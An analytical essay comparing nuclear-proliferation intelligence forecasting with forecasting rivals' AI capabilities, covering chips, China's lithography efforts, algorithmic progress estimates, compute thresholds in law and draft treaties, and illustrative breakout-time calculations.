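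Iraq is famous partly because it was such a bad mistake. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, looks at a much larger set of judgments about intent. He collected 199 testable statements from American intelligence estimates between 1957 and 1966 about whether foreign countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, usually within ten years. A statement counted as correct if the analysts thought the event more likely than not and it happened, or less likely than not and it did not happen. Close to 80 percent were correct, but the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows how much the rate changed:

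| Statements | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| All testable statements | 49% of 43 | 87% of 156 |
| Predicting that a country would seek the bomb | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| Predicting that it would not | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |
| Made with complete certainty | 47% of 15 | 92% of 66 |

In the 1950s the analysts mostly raised false alarms. They wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. Miller concludes that they learned from these failures. He tests several other explanations for their improvement, including new satellites, turnover among senior staff and vaguer language, and finds that none fits well. For example, the satellites mostly photographed other countries, and vague statements were slightly more common in the 1950s than later. The improvement seems to have lasted, since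 89 percent of the statements in a 1974 estimate were correct.

An 80 percent success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most countries never try to build a bomb. By the appendix's counts, always answering "no" would have been right about 63 percent of the time. The analysts of 1957 and 1958 did worse than that. Their successors did much better, so they had learned something about individual countries beyond the fact that few build bombs.

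In Miller's results, statements that gave a narrower period than the usual ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, with other factors held constant. It is evidently easier to tell that a government wants the bomb than to predict when it will act.

According to a chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, analysts of the Soviet military leaned toward the worst plausible case because they believed an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. They also took Soviet plans as given, and almost nobody considered that Moscow might be partly reacting to US actions.

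### Studies of the whole record

Broader studies of nuclear estimates have reached less consistent results. *Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference paper that preceded Montgomery and Mount's *Misestimation* (2014), finds that the United States overestimated some nuclear programs and underestimated others. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a history of proliferation forecasts, concludes that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than most experts expected.

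The political scientist Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. Most errors were underestimates, which since the 1960s have been ten times as common as overestimates. He treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

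This can be reconciled with Yusuf's history and Miller's false alarms, because Miller examines whether a country wanted the bomb, while Bollfrass examines how well agencies tracked its progress. Both patterns can be true if outsiders tend to overestimate how many governments will try for a bomb and then underestimate the few that do. American intelligence underestimated what Pakistan and North Korea could do, for example, even though Bollfrass notes that neither hid its ambitions very well.

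Some of his other findings suggest that more data may not make estimates more accurate. Estimates were worse for large and complex programs, even though these gave analysts more to look at, and for programs that relied on imports, although foreign purchases should leave evidence. International inspections did help, even when inspectors checked only the accounts of declared sites.

### Physical bottlenecks and political choices

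Forecasts seem to do best where analysts can measure a physical bottleneck and worst where the answer depends on a political choice. The Urals estimate and the discovery of every Soviet production center by 1965 support the first part of this claim, and the false alarms of the 1950s and the mistake over Iraq in 2002 fit the second. There is also good reason to expect this pattern, because a diffusion plant needs electricity regardless of what Soviet leaders intend, while a government may not yet have decided whether to build a bomb.

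But there are large exceptions. Analysts measured heavy water and still got the date of the Soviet bomb wrong, and they underestimated uranium ore by a factor of at least four. Analysts in the 1960s were right about political intent nearly nine times in ten, a better rate than for many of the physical estimates.

Physical measurements were useful when analysts knew which production method the other side was using, but not when they had assumed the wrong one. The CIA knew that Verkh-Neyvinsk was a diffusion plant, so the plant's power lines were useful evidence. It did not know about the graphite reactor in 1949 or the centrifuges in 1964, and more precise figures for heavy water or diffusion would not have helped. Forecasting a rival's AI capabilities from its chip count likewise requires an assumption about how the rival trains its models.

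This evidence comes from a small and lopsided sample. Only about ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Miller's 199 statements come from one government in seven different years, and a fifth of them concern West Germany and Japan. Successive statements about the same country are hardly independent, and he excluded another 54 as too vague to score. The evidence on material comes mostly from one adversary, the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt describes a colleague's success in the CIA's own journal, and remarks that such confirmation "happens all too seldom in the intelligence business."

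Findings from past cases may not apply to new ones either. Kaplow, in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), questions the usual assumption that the same forces drive countries toward the bomb in every period, because the technology has become easier to obtain and an international regime now discourages its spread.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If American analysts warned that West Germany might seek a bomb, and Washington then pressed it not to, Miller's method would score the warning as a false alarm. Some of the mistakes of 1957 and 1958 may have been of this kind, but no one can tell how many.

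## Whether chips, compute or model weights resemble fissile material

Highly enriched uranium suits forecasters because no uranium bomb works without it, few states can make it, nobody can copy it, and inspectors can weigh it. Nothing in AI has all of these properties. Chips are physical objects and have some of them. Compute is the work that chips do over time, so 1,000 chips running for one month supply as much as 500 running for two. Model weights have the least in common with uranium.

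### Nine properties

| Property | Fissile material | Chips | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No bomb without it | Essential for training and running models, but a rival can rent them | Essential, in amounts that fall as methods improve | Essential for running a model, but a rival can train its own |
| Scarcity | Few states can make it | Few firms can make the best ones | As scarce as the chips | None after publication |
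| Excludability | High | Fairly high, despite smuggling | High for rented chips, whose owner can cut off access | Depends on secrecy, and nil after publication |
| Countability | By weight | By unit, though types differ in speed | In FLOP, by whoever runs the chips | No way to count copies |
| Detectability at a distance | Weak radiation at close range; large plants visible from the air | Poor singly, good in a large data center | Power use hints at the amount but not the purpose | None |
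| Does use consume it? | Yes | No | Yes, and idle time is lost too | No |
| Loss of value | Negligible | Over several years | Immediate | Within months, for a leading model |
| Civilian uses | Few | Very many | Very many | Very many |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced chip factory | Impossible | Trivial |

Uranium stays usable almost indefinitely, so a state can accumulate it slowly. Even Iran's rebuilt Arak reactor would eventually have made enough plutonium for a bomb. Compute can't be saved up this way, because the time a chip sits idle is lost. A rival that spent eight years training a model on a few chips would probably finish with one that others had long since surpassed.

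Small hidden holdings therefore matter less in AI than in a bomb program, at least when the forecast is about whether a rival can match the leader. They matter more when the concern is a fixed danger, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even after better models exist.

Model weights also differ from uranium because they can be copied. Ten bombs need ten times the uranium of one, but a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow.

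### Chips as centrifuges

In their uranium appendix, Sastry and colleagues point out that chips can be graded by operations per watt, much as uranium is graded by level of enrichment. A model below some level of capability then corresponds to low-enriched uranium, and a model above it to highly enriched uranium. But they concede in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge, in which case a data center is more like an enrichment plant.

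Comparing chips to centrifuges rather than uranium makes the analogy more useful for forecasting. Sastry and colleagues note that enrichment capacity is the main determinant of breakout time. If chips are centrifuges, FLOP correspond to separative work and model weights to the enriched product. An analyst can then estimate the rate of work by multiplying the number of chips by the FLOP each performs in a given period, just as one would multiply the number of centrifuges by the separative work each does.

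The corrected analogy still has gaps, some of which the appendix describes. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports than nuclear material. Much nuclear inspection also relies on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, so inspectors can tell from a sample how far uranium has been enriched. An idle chip carries no comparable trace of the models it helped to train.

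### A concentrated supply chain

Sastry and colleagues think compute may be easier to track than nuclear technology in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research center, gives a range of one to three suppliers for some steps in its summary of the work. By contrast, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear export rules, controls a list of goods with both nuclear and civilian uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

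The best-known of these companies are Nvidia, which dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that TSMC uses to print circuits. The comparison is inexact, since many of the nuclear goods are parts and materials, while ASML sells some of the most complicated machines ever built. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that its most advanced type of machine has more than 100,000 components. A country that wants to do without ASML also has to replace much of this supplier network.

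Production is also concentrated within China's chip industry, where this helps forecasters more. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as the only Chinese contract manufacturer able to make 7-nanometer-class chips, the most advanced that China produces. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) considers its 7-nanometer capacity a more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia than chip design ability. An analyst who can estimate SMIC's output therefore has a rough limit on China's domestic supply of advanced AI chips, however many firms design them.

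### The case against the analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects first that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and debates about it are hard to separate from debates about weapons.

Controlling AI chips is seriously difficult because harmless and dangerous work can run on the same chips, and telling the two apart may require intrusive monitoring of users. A regulator who tracks reactor fuel, by contrast, can ignore the people who use the electricity. Supporters reply that controls would leave most chips alone. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim told podcast host Rob Wiblin that the controls concern data-center chips, and that the chips in tanks and rockets are more like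 those in a washing machine. According to the Leverhulme Centre, data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Those shares must have risen during the AI boom. Even if they had not, the reply would only distinguish data centers from washing machines, not one use of a data center from another.

AI's generality matters to forecasters mainly because it makes a rival's chips or models weaker evidence of the rival's purpose. A large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is suspicious because it has few civilian uses, and Sastry and colleagues concede that capable models have many more. A hundred thousand AI chips could belong to a weapons project or to a company that sells chatbots. An analyst can still calculate the most those chips could do, but their owner may be doing much less with them.

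AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no input that governments can reliably keep from others. On this view, the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls.

The argument overstates how easily states can be denied nuclear material. AI Frontiers describes plutonium and enriched uranium as specialized minerals of limited availability, but states manufacture both. American analysts who relied on the scarcity of ore in 1949 badly underestimated the Soviet supply. The industrial technology is harder to obtain, but it has spread too. Iran built its own centrifuges, and Sastry and colleagues note that North Korea advanced its program partly through illegal supply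 networks. Chips and enriched uranium both depend on technology that is difficult to reproduce, and governments have restricted both with only partial success.

Chips are also much easier to withhold than the other inputs to AI. Heim argues that people can copy data and algorithms, but two users cannot have full use of the same chip at the same time. Rented chips are even easier to withhold, because the owner can end the customer's access, while a chip that has left the country is hard to get back.

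Analysts can forecast a rival's AI capabilities even if no one can keep chips from it. If a rival could openly buy every chip it wanted, export controls would have failed, but an analyst with the sales records could make a better estimate than is possible now. Smuggling makes forecasts worse because it adds chips the analyst may not know about.

Two of AI Frontiers' other points raise more serious problems for forecasts. Better algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same chips, and using ever more compute may stop producing large gains. If that happened, a follower with fewer chips could catch up with the leader earlier than a forecast based on chips would predict. AI Frontiers adds that open models a little behind the best may be good enough for most business and military purposes. Forecasters could then infer little about a country's military use of AI from its shortage of chips,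 unless that use required the strongest models or many copies of a model.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how long control could last. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up. Heim and Wiblin also expect governments to be able to control compute usefully for only a limited time, perhaps a decade or two, because training methods keep improving. A forecaster therefore has to ask how long the shortage of chips will last.

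### China's chipmaking in late 2026

AI Frontiers argues that the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary and that Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. The lithography machine is the hardest thing for them to replace. It shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind of lithography machine. The best ones, immersion machines, focus the light through water, and chipmakers can use them to make 7-nanometer chips by exposing the same layer of the chip repeatedly. Mass-producing much more advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML has built commercial EUV machines, and according to the AI Futures Project, export controls have kept all of them out of China since 2019.

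TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer ones, while SMIC is still improving its 7-nanometer class. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's leading phone processor found more tightly packed circuits but a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals. SMIC also still depends on foreign equipment. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's celebrated 7-nanometer chips to DUV machines that China stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect.

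China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that reportedly plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML typically supplies roughly 130 immersion machines a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The first Chinese machines are for testing on production lines, nobody has published their speed or accuracy, and late deliveries of Japanese parts have held back output. Even if all 25 worked well, they would be a modest addition to the roughly 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024.

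China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers working under false names built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). As of August 2026, it had generated EUV light but had not exposed a wafer. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

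In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 percent Chinese parts and is three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 watts, about a fortieth of the roughly 600 watts that ASML's production sources deliver. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubted China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, had yet to hear of mass production using a Chinese DUV machine that had caused excitement a few years earlier.

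Chinese state media are more confident. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that Huawei has brought its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. If Huawei meets that date, the chip will be real competition for Nvidia, but an earlier design does not by itself give China more capacity to manufacture chips.

### How long the chip bottleneck may last

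The AI Futures Project has tried to forecast when China will stop depending on foreign lithography. The forecast is for large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines, so first deliveries in 2026 do not refute it. One method takes the time the global industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the year China started. The other finds the ASML machine most similar to China's best current prototype and adds the years ASML took to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use.

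| Chinese machine | Method | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | Whole industry | 2032 (2002 + 30 years) | 2038 (2011 + 27 years) |
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | Closest ASML machine | 2033 (2025 + 8 years) | 2036 (2025 + 11 years) |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | Whole industry | 2038 (2015 + 23 years) | 2044 (2021 + 23 years) |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | Closest ASML machine | 2037 (2025 + 12 years) | 2039 (2025 + 14 years) |

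These dates come from the history of one company, which is a weak basis, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The CIA similarly used Western experience in 1948 to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. A follower can avoid the leader's mistakes. China knows, for example, that ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin. China has also hired former ASML staff, hacked the company and put large sums of state money into the effort, and AI may speed up the research. But Chinese suppliers have much less experience than ASML's suppliers, and Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that even some ordinary DUV machines need.

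Other forecasts have earlier dates. The AI Futures Project cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV ones. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance that the answer to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) would be yes. These forecasts can all be right, because a company can offer a machine for sale years before chipmakers use it in volume. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

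The concentration of chipmaking is therefore temporary, as AI Frontiers argues, but for EUV it will probably outlast the period most AI forecasts cover. Even if the Shenzhen prototype produced its first chips in 2028, China would be unlikely to make large numbers of chips with EUV by 2030. The dates for DUV are less certain. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC uses them for commercial production, the AI Futures Project's range will look too late.

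China can also increase production before its own machines are ready, because it can still buy some immersion DUV machines from ASML. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling immersion machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing those they already have, but it had not become law by August. So an analyst should watch how many chips China can make as well as how advanced they are, since a rival can partly compensate for slower chips by using more of them.

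### What an analyst can bound

An analyst can use published weights to estimate a rival's minimum capabilities, since a rival with enough chips to run the best open-weight model has at least that model's capabilities. The rival may also have privately trained a better model or stolen one without anyone noticing, so the analyst can't infer a maximum from published weights.

A rival's chips set a maximum only on its compute. If a rival has 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip for arithmetic common in training, they could perform at most 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. At an average of 40 percent of top speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Better algorithms can make those operations more productive, but the rival cannot exceed the maximum without more chips, faster chips or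 less precise arithmetic.

The number of chips a rival has also limits what it can do with a model it has copied, because that number determines how many copies it can run at once.

Of the three candidates, chips are the most useful to a forecaster because they are physical objects from which an outsider can estimate compute. The limit probably holds best over a year or two, while factories and lithography machines are slow to add. It fails if the analyst overlooks chips that the rival has smuggled in or rents abroad. It could also fail, as the CIA's heavy-water estimate did, if the rival has found another way to make its material. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, are working on an EUV source based on a particle accelerator, although the AI Futures Project regards such alternatives as early and doubtful.

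An exact count of a rival's chips tells an analyst only how much training the rival could do. The analyst must still estimate how much compute a given AI capability requires, because physics does not fix that amount as it does the separative work (SWU) needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium.

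## How much compute a given AI capability requires

The closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity is the training compute needed to reach a stated capability. Unlike the uranium needed for a given bomb design, this amount depends on how the developer trains the model, and it falls every year. An estimate that was correct in 2024 would now be far too high.

### Scaling laws and the falling requirement

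Researchers infer the quantity from models that already exist, using the scaling laws that link performance to compute. These hold only while the method stays the same, and each further gain of the same size takes another multiplication of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale, uses the relationship

capability = k·ln(F) + b

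F is the training compute in FLOP. The constant k sets how much capability a developer gains from a given percentage increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. When b rises, the same capability takes less compute. The paper finds that b rose by 0.297 units a year among leading models and that k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

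Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, because better data may contribute more to it than better algorithms do.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in several ways. Some pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Others fit a statistical model, like the equation above, to many AI models at once. A few train models with old and new methods and compare them, as in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

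*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. Its author, Anson Ho, had worked on several of them. The best-known estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024, is that the compute needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, falls roughly threefold each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got the same central figure in 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, with progress of 1.6-fold a year if the data and the size of the model stay fixed. Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) is at the high end and covers how fast followers can repeat what leaders have done.

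| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | None |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Methods, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.2× | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
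| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher's overall view | Followers catching up | 20× | 2–200× |

The ranges have widened as evidence has come in. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 2024 study's original range as a halving of the required compute every 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold reduction a year. With newer data, the top of that range is 64-fold a year.

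The cost of running models provides a partial check on the 2024 estimate for pretraining. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. That rate is close to the 2024 estimate, but it provides little evidence about newer training methods.

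### Why the estimates differ

Good data are scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret and because tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to follow one measure of capability for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Drawing lines through the most efficient models can give absurd results, such as an apparent 30,000-fold gain per year at one capability level.

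The estimates also count different things. Developers now filter their training data heavily and generate much of it with other models, but Gundlach deliberately excludes the resulting gains from the low figure. Ho thinks data account for most of the gains, partly because the algorithms have not changed enough to explain them. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, although they came out almost six years apart and a tenfold yearly gain over that time would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient.

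Another explanation is that some methods give their full benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. A Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and a twenty-sixth to match one trained with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If the trend continues to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the total advantage of modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly because of the switch to Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that gains that seem to come from a steady flow of new inventions may come from one old invention that helps more as developers add compute.

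A rate of algorithmic progress measured on the largest training runs may not hold for a rival with few chips. The study suggests that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of better algorithms could amount to only a twentyfold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. But its experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so its figures for modern training runs are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

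Ho concludes that the requirement falls "several times per year" but declines to defend any exact number, and most of the ranges in the table include rates above 40-fold. An analyst who wants a minimum time, as in a nuclear breakout estimate, should therefore not use the threefold rate just because it is the most quoted.

### Whether followers gain faster than leaders

A follower has to repeat what somebody has already done. Scher distinguishes how fast followers catch up from frontier progress, which is how fast the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone has used with them.

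Followers have some advantages. They know that the capability is within reach, they can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation), and they may learn how the leader did it. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim calls new ideas "compute multipliers." Leading American companies have stopped publishing many details of their designs, but he says people could still learn them at the right parties in San Francisco. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, asks in the same interview whether such ideas can be followed like recipes or depend on skills that people can learn only on the job, as in chipmaking. Heim suspects that unwritten skill matters less in AI because the field is so young.

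Scher examined models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels, and by a weighted average of 57-fold. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly what a 60-fold yearly decline would produce.

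A critic replied that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median didn't change, so the critic withdrew the point. Other objections remained. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves, and newer models reason at length before answering, so extra inference compute accounts for some of the apparent saving in training. Still, the two made similar forecasts for a particular DeepSeek model. Scher expected developers to match it a year later with a twentieth of the compute, and the critic expected a thirteenth.

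Followers probably do gain efficiency faster, at least on tests, but the difference is smaller than the 60-fold and threefold figures suggest. Part of the gap arises because the first figure covers all recent training methods and the second covers only pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rate of about ninefold for the most efficient models at each date, regardless of who made them.

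### Inference and reinforcement learning

When nearly all of a model's compute went into pretraining, a single number described its compute requirements fairly well. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so they use far more compute for inference. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved performance by as much as roughly ten times more training compute would have.

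The model trained with the most compute is no longer reliably the best one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A forecaster who assumed that a better model would need at least as much compute as GPT-4.5 would have been wrong within months.

Training compute and inference compute can also partly replace each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut a model's inference compute tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute for training. A rival short of training compute could presumably do the opposite by training a weaker model and running it longer on each problem. The compute required for a given capability is then a range of combinations of training and inference rather than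 a single number.

How much this helps the rival depends on what it wants the model for. Scher cites a paper in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each, so inference for a few hundred of them would cost a government very little. Serving millions of people takes much more compute. Heim gives the example of a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, during which nobody else can use those chips.

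Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what counts as training, because the model has to run inference to produce its many attempts. Using finished models to write training data for new ones has the same effect. Heim expects the distinction between training and deployment to become increasingly fuzzy.

Even the amount of inference a chip can do is changing. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counted only FLOP per second would have missed much of that growth.

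### Thresholds in law and treaty drafts

Governments have had to choose a number anyway, because compute is something they can define before anyone has trained the model. The best-known proposals for a ban and the main laws use quite different ones:

| Training compute | Where it appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | The model becomes a "controlled model" with special requirements |
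| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes "high impact capabilities" and systemic risk |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025) | Training is illegal |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Same draft | Further training of an existing model is illegal |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Same draft | Training needs approval and monitoring |

The Trump administration withdrew the American framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The European figure is still in force. *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, text as of July 2026) also obliges the European Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The rules became enforceable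 on August 2, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The European threshold dates from 2023, when it identified models in GPT-4's class. It does this less well now, for two reasons. First, more and more models exceed it, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Second, models trained with far less compute now match those it was meant to cover. In Scher's data, the compute needed to score just under GPT-4 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in all. By then, a developer could match GPT-4 with on the order of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

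Even identifying which models have passed the threshold is not easy. Epoch AI finds candidates partly by looking for models that score at least as high on tests as the weaker models known to have used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This worked well when only a huge training run could produce such a score, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher helped write, deliberately sets its limits lower. Its ban begins slightly below the compute of strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, to allow for some algorithmic progress. Between 50 and 100 existing models would have exceeded it. The monitoring limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

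The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Its drafters calculated that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, which makes an illegal training run possible but impractical. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the allowance would have to drop from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years to give the same protection. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods, in addition to restricting chips.

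Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that any limit on compute would become useless if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Governments might struggle to find the chips well before that point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the amount of compute required falls, detecting hidden facilities becomes impractical sooner than tracking new chips or policing known sites.

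### An illustrative breakout time

The draft treaty's sum for 16 chips is a small breakout calculation. In general form, like the division of enrichment work by centrifuge capacity, it is

t = C/(N·p·u)

C is the training compute needed, N the number of chips, p each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and u the average share of that speed that the developer achieves. Suppose again that a rival has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, and that C is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The chips together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, so the training run takes 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days. These inputs are illustrative and describe no real country.

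Now suppose that a year passes and C falls, or that the analyst has the number of chips wrong by a factor of five:

| Compute needed | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 723 days | 145 days | 29 days |
| A third of that (3× progress) | 241 days | 48 days | 10 days |
| A tenth of that (10× progress) | 72 days | 14 days | 3 days |

Errors in C and N multiply, so if C could be three times lower and N five times higher, the true time could be 15 times shorter than the estimate. Independent errors partly cancel on average, so threefold and fivefold ranges combine to about sevenfold, but an analyst looking for the worst case has to use 15. The treaty's drafters also assumed less precise arithmetic, at which an H100 runs twice as fast, and average utilization of 50 percent, which together reduce the estimate from 145 days to about 58.

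An analyst can update a uranium breakout estimate by updating the stock and the centrifuge count. An AI estimate also requires revising the amount of compute the capability needs, which experts say changes by anywhere from under twofold to 60-fold a year.

Falling compute requirements also mean that a rival can sometimes finish sooner by starting later, which has no counterpart in enrichment. With 20,000 chips and no fall in C, the run in the table takes almost 24 months. If C falls threefold a year and the rival cannot change methods halfway through, it can finish in about 19 months by waiting eight and a half months and then training for eleven. An analyst could mistake the wait for a lack of interest.

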